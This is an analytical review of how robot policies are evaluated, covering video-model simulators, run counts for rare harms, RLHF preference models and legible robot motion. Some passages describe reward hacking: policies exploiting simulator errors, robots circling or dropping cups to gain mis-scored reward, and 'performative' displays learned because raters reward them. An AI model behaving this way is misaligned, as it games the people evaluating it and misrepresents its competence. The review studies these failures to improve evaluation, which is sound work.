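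In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team turned the video generator Veo 2 into a simulator for a two-armed robot. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate the views from four cameras, given a picture of the scene and a sequence of robot poses. The policy chooses its next actions based on the generated views, Veo generates the result, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

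The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which varied in object position, background and wording. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. The team also tested the policies on real robots in the same 80 combinations, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

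Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The team measured errors in ranking with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this takes the largest real gap between it and any policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps. Suppose that three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and a simulator swaps the top two:

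mean maximum rank violation = (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.07

A perfect ranking scores 0.

The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up, none of which had appeared in the policies' training. They recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. The real results largely matched this prediction, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. If the correlation was calculated from only these four conditions, one at least as strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in seven.

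The videos also showed how the policy failed, which a success rate would not have revealed. In many of its failures with new objects, the robot went for the wrong object. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with hazards that would be difficult or dangerous to stage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only scenes that contained a hazard, required both the picture and the request to determine the safe action, and included some ambiguity, such as which of several bottles the user meant. In one simulated run, someone asked the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. The robot behaved the same way when the team recreated these scenes with real props.

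These examples show that the simulator can find real dangers, but not how many it misses. It also makes mistakes. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The team says that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and that the simulator can't yet generate consistent runs of a minute or more. An eight-second run is probably too short to show a robot carrying water across a kitchen, or harm caused later by something the robot left on the floor.

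### Why high correlations can mislead

The policies succeeded less often in Veo than on the real robots. Correlation ignores this kind of error. If three policies succeed 60%, 75% and 90% of the time on real robots, and 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in a simulator, the correlation is a perfect 1. A buyer could use that simulator to choose a policy, but not to estimate how often the policy will fail.

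Other video models make policies look too successful, which is worse for safety. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but showed a clean lift instead. The likely reason is that it had seen mostly successes in training. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates from a video model with those from a physics simulator and fitted a straight line:

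rate in the video model = 0.919 × rate in the physics simulator + 0.087

On this line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 18% of the time. The improved model in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size may still allow a strong policy to be told from a weak one, but it is far too large for checking whether a robot fails less than 1% of the time.

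Making a world model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make its estimates more accurate. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), more training on failed runs reduced the model's optimism but lowered its estimates for successful actions as well as failing ones. A model can also get the success rate right while simulating the runs incorrectly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that tracked success rates best did not faithfully reproduce how policies fail.

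Physics simulators are less prone to inventing objects, but their images have to be realistic enough for the policy to act as it would in the real world. Jain and colleagues scanned real rooms with an ordinary camera and built a digital copy of each in under an hour. They then ran several well-known policies 50 times per task in the copies and 20 times in the real rooms. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.90 across six environments and was 0.81 in the worst. With 20 real runs, each policy's real average could have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

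To get these results, Jain and colleagues first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other rooms. Without this, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. The score is therefore for a slightly altered version of the policy that a customer would use.

They also tested Ctrl-World, an open-source video model, which often hallucinated when the robot touched objects and clearly misranked the policies (a rank violation of 0.22). Yet in *BWM* (2026), Ctrl-World had the highest correlation of the six video models tested, at 0.986. That test compared the scores of five versions of a single policy in each video model with their results in a physics simulator. Ranking versions of one policy that differ in ability is probably easier than ranking different policies in various real rooms.

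Some tests of simulators also don't check whether they can predict what a robot would do in a situation it has never met. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six policies' success rates in a world model had a correlation of 0.983 with their real success rates. But the model received the actions that each policy had already taken in the real run, so the policy never had to react to the generated images. The test therefore checked only whether the model can predict the results of known actions.

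*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulation. A laboratory that always picks the policy with the highest simulated score makes such exploitation more likely.

### How many runs a rare harm needs

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, we need enough clean runs that a policy with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all:

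0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 clean runs, or about 300. The number grows quickly for rarer failures:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% bound to 473. If a policy completed one run in each of DeepMind's 80 combinations without harming anything, the upper bound on its rate of harm would still be 3.7%.

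Simulation makes it practical to test a policy over many more runs. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced a real-world benchmark of eight policies in a video model, using about 100 hours of computing time on H100 chips. But a bound on the failure rate from simulated runs applies only to failures in the simulator. If the simulator shows only half of the spills that would really happen, a bound of 1% in simulation is a bound of 2% in the kitchen, and more simulated runs won't reveal the difference.

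The runs must also cover enough different situations. If a policy completes 30 runs in each of ten kitchens without failing, and whether it fails depends entirely on the kitchen, the 300 runs contain only ten independent tests. The upper bound on the share of kitchens where the policy fails is then 26%.

Running the same trials in simulation and on a real robot can correct for a biased simulator. Suppose a policy spills in 4% of 5,000 simulated runs. In 200 further trials run both ways, it spills 3% of the time in simulation and 6% in reality. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the original 4% gives a corrected spill rate of 7%. This works for common failures, but 200 real runs will probably contain no example of a very rare harm.

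Testing only the situations where the harm can occur is more efficient. Suppose a child is close to the robot in one delivery out of 1,000. If the robot completes 299 test runs with a child nearby and scalds nobody, the upper bound on its rate of scalding a child is 1% in those situations and 1 in 100,000 overall. Reaching the same bound by testing ordinary deliveries at random would take about 300,000 runs. However, the overall figure is only as accurate as the estimate of how often a child is nearby. DeepMind's hazard tests could support this kind of calculation if someone knew how often each hazard occurs in real homes.

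### Weighing rare and severe harms

An average success rate treats all failures alike, so an evaluator who cares about severity has to assign costs. Suppose that one policy spills cold water on the floor in 5% of runs and never hurts anyone. Another spills in only 1% of runs, but also scalds somebody in one run out of 10,000. If a spill on the floor costs 1 and a scald costs S, the average costs are:

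first policy: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

second policy: 0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × S

The second policy is better if S is below 400 and worse if S is above 400. More simulated runs would make the probabilities more precise, but they wouldn't determine how many wet floors are as bad as a scalded child.

People who refuse to trade injuries against successes could instead set a limit on the risk of serious injury and compare success rates only among the policies that meet it. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and verifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a serious injury.

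Another option is to average the cost over only the worst 1% of runs. If a scald costs 100, the second policy has the lower average cost over all runs (0.02 compared with 0.05). But over its worst 1% of runs, its average cost is about 2, compared with 1 for the first policy, so an evaluator using this measure would choose the first policy. This measure is sensitive to rare disasters, so its results can be misleading if the simulator fails to show them.

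### Who chooses the situations

The expected score depends on which situations go into the average. Suppose one policy succeeds 99% of the time in an empty kitchen and 80% of the time when a child is present, while another succeeds 95% of the time in both. The first has the higher expected score if children are present in fewer than about 21% of deliveries, as in a childless couple's home, and the second if they are present in more, as in a nursery.

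A manufacturer that picks the test situations can influence which policy scores best, even without cheating. DeepMind chose the tasks and the edits in its study, and used a Gemini model to assess which hazards were suitable for the safety tests. A hazard that Gemini doesn't recognise might never enter the test, and a policy from the same model family might well miss it too.

Buyers have a good claim to choose situations that match where they will use the robot. Jain and colleagues make this easier, since a buyer could in principle scan their own room. But other people are at risk too. An average over all deliveries can look excellent even if nearly all the danger falls on a few people, such as children or wheelchair users, who are close to the floor. A regulator could require a minimum score for each of these groups. If manufacturers also published separate results for each type of situation,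 anyone who disagreed with the weights could recalculate the average.

### What an injured person may want to know

Someone scalded by a robot might object that its expected score doesn't establish what happened in their kitchen, whether it was avoidable or who is responsible. A company may owe them an explanation, and perhaps compensation, even if its policy was the best available.

Courts often consider the actual event as well. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care. This requires a counterfactual about one patient, which a hospital's average results can't always supply.

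If the robot took a route with a 10% spill risk when a 1% route was available, the spill rates are enough to show at least a 90% chance that the safer route would have prevented the injury, whether or not the same conditions endanger both routes. If the chosen route's risk was only 1.5%, that chance could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on whether the same conditions endanger both routes. A court that asks whether prevention was more likely than not could not then settle the question from the spill rates alone.

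Simulating the robot another million times won't narrow that range. Recordings from the run and an inspection of the floor might, because they can show what caused the spill and whether it would have affected the other route.

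## What raters compare when they watch short clips

An average over thousands of runs needs a score for each run. For many tasks nobody can write that score as a formula, so engineers try to learn it from people. A rater watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A program then searches for a reward function that would explain many such choices, where a reward function is a rule that gives every step a number. This is a form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies also use to train chatbots.

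To turn raters' choices into numbers, the program needs an assumption about what raters compare. If they compare something else, the reward function can be wrong even when every rater is careful and honest.

### Partial return

In the method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, the assumption is that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards collected within it. If the two segments have partial returns R₁ and R₂:

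P(rater prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

When two segments have equal partial returns, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. When the first segment's partial return is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. The program adjusts the reward function to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what this leaves out. A robot crossing a grid loses 1 point with every step, so it does best by reaching its goal quickly. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will be indifferent between them.

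Raters might compare two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car loses points for the scrape, while the crash hasn't happened yet.

### Regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. Let V be the highest total reward that a robot could still collect from a given position. If every action has a predictable result:

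regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Suppose that both grid clips start five steps from the goal, where V is −5. The robot that moves towards the goal ends three steps away, and the other ends seven steps away:

towards the goal: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

away from the goal: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

The model applies the same kind of formula to these numbers, with lower regret counting as better. It predicts that 98% of the time, raters will choose the robot moving towards the goal.

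When results depend on chance, this version of regret counts bad luck as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore add a correction for luck at every step. Let Q be the average total reward if the robot takes a certain action and then does everything as well as possible. The luck in a step is the amount by which the result beat that average:

luck = reward + V(next position) − Q(action)

Adding this to the first formula cancels the result, and leaves:

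regret of a step = V(position) − Q(action)

We can apply this to the two robots carrying hot water by treating each delivery as a single step. If a dry delivery is again worth 1 point, Q is 0.90 for robot A's route and 0.99 for robot B's, and V is 0.99 for both robots.

| | Robot A (risky route, no spill) | Robot B (safer route, spill) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0 |
| Regret without the correction | −0.01 | 0.99 |
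| Luck | 0.10 | −0.99 |
| Regret with the correction | 0.09 | 0 |

Without the correction, A looks much better than B. Corrected regret, which is a process score, is zero for B, and its values for the two routes equal the degrees of blame that Halpern's formula gave them.

Ignoring luck also helps the program learn which risks are worth taking. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0 points or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. Raters who always follow partial return prefer a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, whichever prize is on offer, so the program can't learn from their choices whether the robot should gamble. Raters who follow regret prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, even the clip where the robot loses, and prefer the safe clip to both if the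 prize is 9.

### The delivery study

To find out which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught raters a computer game about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, coins were worth $1, and roadblocks cost $1. The raters drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

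The researchers recruited 143 people online. They excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences.

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its *loss*, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people chose. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability (a geometric average):

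| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the rater's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Weighted mix of partial return and the values at the start and end | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted raters' choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. Raters could also rate two clips as equally good, and no model here can do better than chance on those answers. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between the models may be smaller for ordinary clips.

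The weighted mix shows where people's judgments differed from the regret model. They gave the van's final position nearly as much weight as the money it made, which is close to the model's weighting, but they gave its starting position only about half the weight it has in the model. If two vans drive equally well but one starts and finishes in positions worth $10 more, their regret is the same, yet these weights favour the better-placed van by about $4. Circumstances similarly influenced Müller's raters, who marked a detector down more for missing someone on the tracks than someone on the platform.

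The regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often than partial return did when there were between 18 and 90 choices to learn from. With about 180 or more, both models always did.

However, partial return managed this only after the researchers collected extra clips to help it, including some that ended early. With the original clips alone, it produced driving that was worse than random. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change a comparison between clips of equal length, so the program can't use these comparisons to determine whether a move costs $1 or earns $1. If it wrongly infers that moves earn money, the van can collect more reward by driving forever than by arriving.

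The study can't show whether raters ignore luck, because every move in the game had a predictable result. The raters also knew exactly what everything was worth, whereas someone judging a household robot usually doesn't.

### Treating a judgement of decisions as a reward

If raters judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, the numbers it learns are *advantages* rather than rewards. An advantage measures how an action compares with the best one, so the best action gets 0 and every worse action gets a negative number. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when engineers add these numbers up over a run and train a policy to raise the total.

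If the numbers are exactly right, nothing goes wrong, because no run can total more than 0 and a robot can reach 0 only by choosing the best action every time. Training is also faster than with the true reward, because the robot finds out immediately whether each action was good.

Small scoring errors can reward the wrong behaviour, though. Suppose the program gives each careful step with the hot water +0.1 instead of 0. A robot that delivers the cup in 20 steps collects 2 points, while one that carefully circles the kitchen for 200 steps collects 20. With −0.1 per careful step, a normal delivery loses 2 points. If dropping the cup ends the run and loses 1 point, the robot does better by dropping it straight away.

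Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, with artificial raters that judged by regret. They compared policies trained to maximise the total score with policies that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two kinds of policy performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which would do better by checking whether a robot could gain points by going in circles.

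Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem only if raters judged by regret. Another remedy, which assumes less about how raters judge, is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward. In the simulations, this brought the score of the best action closer to 0, although some error remained.

Knox and colleagues think this helps to explain why RLHF works well for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to get the highest score for each reply, without adding up scores over a conversation. That makes sense if each score is a judgement of how good a decision was, but it would be a strange way to use a reward.

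### Changing what raters compare

A laboratory can try to get people to follow its preference model instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, taught raters to work out one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how often raters' choices agreed with each rule in a control group and in a group the researchers tried to influence.

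| Method | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing the number had a large effect on both groups, which had about 40 people each. But a laboratory can't normally do this, because calculating the number requires the reward function it is trying to learn.

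Training is more practical. It worked in the original game, but when raters moved to a spaceship game, only those who had learned partial return still followed their rule more than the control group did. Those who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation, even though they agreed with their rule more. The control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time without training, so there was less room for improvement.

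The researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first alternative moved people towards partial return, while the second had no significant effect. These groups had only nine people each, and the training groups had ten, so a few unusual raters could have changed the results.

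Raters trained to compare clips by partial return followed that rule well, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, because several different reward functions can be consistent with the same choices.

Only one of their experiments involved chance. They added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. One group of ten saw the question about decision-making. Another group saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people count the result, including luck. Neither question moved people significantly towards the intended rule, and the second moved them towards regret. Asking about the decision didn't work in the surgery experiment either, so a laboratory that wants process scores probably can't get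 them just by asking for them.

It may be worth collecting both kinds of judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that partial return ranks winning a lottery above losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Knowing what the best action was

Regret is the difference between what a robot did and the best it could have done, so raters can judge by it only if they have some idea of what the best was. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about the task are less likely to have such an idea.

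In the hot-water example, a rater who doesn't realise there was a safer route will think A did the best it could and give it a regret of 0 instead of 0.09. This can happen even if the rater knows exactly how bad a spill is.

A rater who knows more than the robot can also misjudge it. Suppose a puddle on B's route raises the chance of a spill to 60%, and B had no way to detect it. A rater who can see the puddle will conclude that A's route was better, and give B a regret of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. This happens because the formula uses the robot's true situation. To score B fairly, we would need to calculate V and Q from what its sensors could have detected.

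The formula also assumes that the robot will do everything right after the clip ends. A clip might stop as a cup tilts at the edge of a table. A perfect robot would catch the cup, but this one probably wouldn't. A rater who marks the clip down for that reason is making a reasonable forecast about this robot, but the program will treat the low mark as a judgement of the actions in the clip.

Raters might do better if they could see what else the robot could have done. A laboratory could simulate each route many times and show them how often it led to a spill. It could calculate these rates without knowing how bad a spill is, unlike the numbers in the display experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this, and it would help only if somebody had thought to simulate the better route.

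## How motion that shows intent changes a robot's ratings

Raters can see how a robot moves even when they can't see what else it could have done, and a few small movements can make it look thoughtful. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, tested how much such movements affect people's opinions of a robot. Dooley, a character animator at Pixar, animated a wheeled robot opening a door, delivering a drink, showing somebody into a room and asking for help to plug itself in.

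### Forethought and reaction

Four groups of viewers, 273 people in all, saw a robot that showed forethought, a reaction to the result, both or neither. To show forethought, the robot might look around the door handle before acting. To show a reaction, it rolled away briskly after a success or slumped off after a failure. Every viewer saw the robot succeed at two tasks and fail at two. They described what it was trying to do and rated the robot from 1 to 7.

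| Rating | Without → with forethought | Without → with reaction | Failure → success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing | 4.27 → 4.83 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Approachable | 4.54 → 5.05 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Smart (average of competent and intelligent) | no clear effect | 3.86 → 4.72 | 3.86 → 4.74 |
| Confident | no clear effect | no clear effect | 3.96 → 4.68 |
| Safe | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
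| Superior to the viewer | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

(The paper's discussion also credits reactions with making the robot seem more confident, but its results report that effect only for success.)

Forethought made viewers more confident that they knew what the robot was trying to do (their average rating rose from 5.20 to 5.69), but it did not significantly improve their descriptions (p = 0.37). A rater who feels sure about a robot's intention may therefore be no more accurate than one who doesn't. The measure of accuracy was crude, though, because a description counted as correct only if it contained one of two chosen verbs. "Giving a man a drink" would have been marked wrong for not using "serve" or "deliver". The scene affected accuracy much more than forethought did. Descriptions were marked correct 84% of the time for the door, where the goal is obvious,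 and 29% of the time for showing somebody into a room.

Reacting to the result made the robot seem smarter by almost exactly as much as succeeding did, even though the reaction doesn't help deliver drinks. If the two effects simply add up, a robot that fails and slumps and a robot that succeeds without reacting would both score about 4.3 for smartness.

The viewers' judgment may still have been reasonable, because a real robot can slump at the right moment on its own only if it has detected that it failed, and a robot that detects its failures can ask for help or try again. In this experiment, though, the animator supplied the reaction. A laboratory could make a real robot look just as smart by using an external sensor to trigger the slump.

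### Legible and predictable motion

Dooley used an animator's skills to show intent. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) gave robots a way to calculate motion that does this. They contrast legible motion, which quickly makes the correct goal clear, with predictable motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Moving as people expect can conflict with making the robot's goal clear. If two cups stand close together, people expect a robot to reach straight for its target, but a straight reach leaves them unsure which cup that is until late in the motion. A reach that first swings away from the other cup makes the target clearer but is less expected.

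To calculate legibility, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a goal seems more probable if the motion so far has been an efficient way to approach it. Let V be the lowest cost of reaching a goal from a given position. After seeing a prefix of the motion, the observer's belief in each goal is proportional to:

P(goal) × e^(V(start) − V(current position))

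The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = sum of (weight × P(true goal | motion so far)) / sum of weights

predictability = e^(−cost of the whole motion)

Suppose that two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 30 cm in front of the midpoint between them. We measure distance in units of 10 cm and use the cost from Dragan and Srinivasa's own example, which makes V half the squared distance to the cup. If both cups seem equally likely at first, the belief depends only on x, the distance that the hand has moved to the right:

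P(right cup) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The robot wants the right cup and can take a straight path or a curved one:

| Part of the reach completed | Weight | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 cm right, 50% | 0 cm right, 50% |
| A quarter | 3 | 2.5 cm right, 62% | 10 cm right, 88% |
| Half | 2 | 5 cm right, 73% | 15 cm right, 95% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 7.5 cm right, 82% | 15 cm right, 95% |

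The curved path has a legibility of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the straight path. But its cost is 7.5 instead of 5, so its predictability is about 12 times lower. If the process score measured only efficiency, the robot would lose points for making its goal clear.

Under this formula, a wider swing always raises legibility a little. If the hand goes three times as far to the right at each of the three later stages, legibility rises to just under 0.80, the limit for any path with these weights, and the path's cost rises to 51.5. A robot that maximises only legibility would keep swinging wider for ever-smaller gains.

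Real observers would stop interpreting the motion as the model predicts long before that. The model allows only two explanations, the left cup and the right cup, but a person who sees a hand veer far to one side may think the robot is broken or wants something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped how inefficient the motion could be. They tested seven caps on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they knew which one. Legibility improved as the cap rose to 40, but not beyond that. The researchers had expected it to fall at the highest cap, 320, but it did not clearly do so.

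A follow-up with 90 people showed why. In the first test, many viewers had guessed straight away or waited until the end, so their answers missed any confusion in between. When people saw only the first half of the motion, those in the 320 group were less confident than those in the 40 group and believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal.

The model also depends on what people consider efficient, and they may disagree. For a two-armed robot called HERB, viewers did not find the supposedly predictable reach any more expected than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to move straight to the object without knocking over the other one.

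### Showing what a robot failed to do

Showing intent is harder for a robot that can't complete its task, because it may stop before its goal becomes clear. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motions that show what the robot was attempting. When its hand can't move any further, its elbow, shoulder and base copy the movement the hand would have made. For example, a robot trying to lift a cup that is too heavy raises its elbow, and one pushing a shelf that won't move shifts its body towards the shelf.

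In one study, 120 people watched videos of a robot failing at five impossible tasks. Half saw the robot move in a way meant to show what it was trying to do. The other half saw it repeatedly back away and return to the point where it had failed. In the first group, 95% picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% in the second. The first group was also better at working out why the robot had failed.

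Unlike forethought, this display improved people's understanding. One reason may be that the robot's goal was harder to guess from these scenes. The attempts helped most when the robot was pushing something, since a robot with its hand resting on a shelf could be trying to do many things. They helped less with the cup, because people could already guess that a robot reaching for a cup meant to lift it.

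After seeing both kinds of motion, people considered the robot that made attempts more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it in future, even though it had failed just as completely as the other robot. The better ratings make sense if people were judging how easy the robot would be to help, since somebody who knows that the cup is too heavy can empty it. The ratings would be a mistake if people thought the robot that made attempts was stronger. Kwon and colleagues did not ask people to help the robot or predict what else it could lift, so we don't know whether the extra trust was justified.

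### When legible motion changes what people do

The clearest behavioural benefit comes from robots that share control with a person. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied systems that use a person's joystick movements to guess which object they want, then help steer towards it. If the guess is right, the person can let go of the joystick, but first they have to know what the system has guessed.

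In a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together, participants could identify the system's guess in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and in 96% to 99% with legible motion. In a follow-up test of 15 people with a real robot arm, legible motion raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10 and reduced average joystick input by 27%. Because the reaches took 12% longer, total input fell by only about 18%.

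People put in less effort, which is good evidence that the signal was useful. But in the simulation, some people found the most legible motion too assertive and rated it lower for collaboration. The researchers did not test what happens when the system is confident and wrong. Legible motion might expose the mistake sooner, or it might make the robot harder to overrule.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people whose job was to catch a robot's mistakes. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm during 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole if they thought it was going wrong. The robot would have succeeded without help in either 25% or 75% of attempts, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately unclear.

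The researchers expected legible motion to produce earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no evidence of either. At the two levels of competence, people first intervened after an average of 13.6 and 14.8 seconds when the motion was legible, and after 13.5 and 14.3 seconds when it was predictable. By then the arm had covered 84% to 96% of its path. Almost any motion reveals its goal by that point, so people apparently didn't act on the early information from legible motion. With only ten people in each condition, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

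Legible motion may have made corrections harder to interpret. Programs that learn from corrections often assume that people who push harder are more precise. Wang and colleagues found a weak link between force and precision, and for the incompetent robot it was weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). That test treated every correction as independent, although many came from the same person, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

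Their results for competence are puzzling. They report that people missed 11% of the incompetent robot's failures and 3% of the competent robot's, and conclude that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. But the incompetent robot was due to fail in 48 of 64 attempts, so missing 11% means each person let about five failures through, along with at most 16 successes. About a quarter of the attempts that people left alone should have been failures, but the reported figure is 4%. The figures are nearly consistent if the labels for the two robots were swapped, which would mean people were more lenient towards the competent robot, as the researchers had predicted. The finding that legible motion had no benefit doesn't depend on these labels.

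Sometimes legible motion fails because it signals something that nobody needs to know. In Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. A robot in a hallway is obviously going to the far end, and what people need to know is which side it will pass on. The researchers compared five programs and measured how long before the closest point the two were on course to pass at least 80 cm apart:

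| What the robot's motion signalled | Time in advance | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 seconds | 4.62 |
| Nothing | 0.28 seconds | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 seconds | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the person's path | 1.16 seconds | 5.66 |
| Whichever passing side was already emerging | 1.63 seconds | 5.75 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. Signalling a side chosen at random helped people coordinate with the robot, but they rated that robot no more competent than the one that gave no signal. They gave better ratings only when the robot also adapted to them.

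The researchers then tested another 45 people, who had to listen to a recording and answer questions about it as they walked. These people rated the robots much the same whether or not the robots signalled. Yet the two adaptive programs still settled the passing side 1.8 and 2.4 seconds in advance, compared with 0.8 seconds for the program without signals, a difference that questionnaires alone would have missed.

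Not all of this benefit came from communication. A robot that moves clearly to the left also leaves room on the right, and the programs that signalled a passing side did more to avoid a collision. Goyal and colleagues also chose the timing measure after the experiment, when answers to their question about the clarity of the robot's intent had shown no differences.

### Useful and performative signals

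*Performative legibility* is a display of intent that a robot makes because observers reward it, whether or not it helps the task. Nobody can identify it from the motion alone, because a robot might slump after detecting its failure or because it has learned that slumping gets good ratings. The display may be truthful, unlike motion that conveys a false goal.

Training on ratings could easily produce such displays. In the animation experiment, a reaction added 0.86 to the smartness rating and a success added 0.88. If a laboratory used that rating as its reward, increasing the robot's success rate by ten percentage points would raise the average reward by about 0.09, while teaching it to react to its results would raise it by almost ten times as much. Reacting is probably easier to learn, too. These figures come from animations and from a question about smartness rather than task performance,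 so other raters might give less credit for a reaction, but training would still encourage the robot to react.

Researchers can also change how clearly a robot's motion shows its intent without changing whether the robot succeeds. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system with a setting that runs from highly ambiguous to highly legible motion. In simulated reaching tasks, the robot reached its target every time, both at the most legible setting and with a standard method that ignored legibility. The researchers measured legibility with formulas and did not test the motion on people.

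To find out whether a display is useful, researchers can keep the task the same, add or remove the display, and measure what people do. If people let go of the joystick sooner, choose a side earlier or give better help with the display, it is helping with the task. If only their ratings change, it should not be counted as helping.

Researchers could run the same test on the robot carrying hot water, using cold water instead and having adults stand in for the child. They could compare runs in which the robot slows and turns towards people as it approaches them with runs in which it does neither, and measure how soon people move out of the way and how often the cup spills. Slowing down might reduce spills even if nobody notices it, so they should also test a robot that slows without turning.

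One objection is that a good impression can be valuable in itself. Someone who lives with a robot may reasonably prefer one that seems approachable, even if it delivers drinks no better than an expressionless one. That is a good reason to ask people how comfortable they feel around the robot and report the answer separately. If raters give only one overall score, a robot that spills water can still score well because its manner is pleasant.

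## Robots that convey a false intent to an observer

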